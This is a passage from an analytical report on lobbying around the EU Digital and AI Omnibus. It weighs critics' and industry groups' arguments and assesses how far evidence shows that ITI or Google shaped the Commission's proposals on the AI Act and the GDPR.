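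Human rights and privacy groups objected to the package as a whole. Amnesty International's *How EU proposals to “simplify” tech laws will roll back our rights* (2026) described a coordinated effort to weaken corporate accountability across several areas of law, and the privacy group NOYB accused the Commission of favouring large technology companies. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU’s Digital and AI Omnibus* is more measured and in some ways more damaging. The think tank objected that the Commission had not fully assessed the effects of its proposals and relied on one-sided estimates of savings. It warned that several changes meant to simplify the law could make it less certain.

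The industry's best argument was that standards were missing. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) called for settling the delay first, so that lawmakers could examine the rest without "artificial time pressure". The co-legislators agreed that late standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made compliance harder than expected. Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry* reports a second argument, about overlapping rules. DIGITALEUROPE's director general said that makers of machines, medical devices and radio equipment already faced strict safety law. The co-legislators were less persuaded by this, and replied in the agreed text that the AI Act deals with risks specific to AI and generally adds to product law without duplicating it.

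ITI has not responded to the study. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *Information Technology Industry Council did not respond* records that the centre, which tracks companies' conduct on human rights, invited it to reply. The centre says Google, Meta and Microsoft did not respond either. ITI's silence is not an admission, and associations often ignore such invitations.

The study shows that the Commission and the industry wanted many of the same things, but not that one persuaded the other. Officials could see that the standards were late without lobbyists telling them. The two groups also chose their examples by starting from the changes the Commission had made and looking for lobbyists who had wanted them, which leaves out requests the Commission ignored. Critics of the omnibus got some of what they wanted too, including the public database, but few people would conclude that they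 wrote that part of the law.

Parliament and the Council had both settled on fixed dates before ITI signed the April statement, so the statement cannot have produced those dates. The associations mostly lost on the points that were still open, though their lobbying may have persuaded officials earlier or prevented something stricter.

Successive drafts, meeting minutes or distinctive wording copied from a lobbyist's letter would be better evidence. The study's evidence on the GDPR comes closest to this. In August 2025 Google asked the German government to support limits on people's requests for their own data, and Germany pressed the Commission for limits of its own. The Commission then proposed letting companies refuse abusive requests. Google's request may have reached the Commission through Germany, although Google had suggested different wording.

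There is no similar record of ITI's request on sensitive data influencing the Commission. Google asked for almost the same change in its own submission, so if lobbying did persuade the Commission, it may have been Google's lobbying rather than ITI's.
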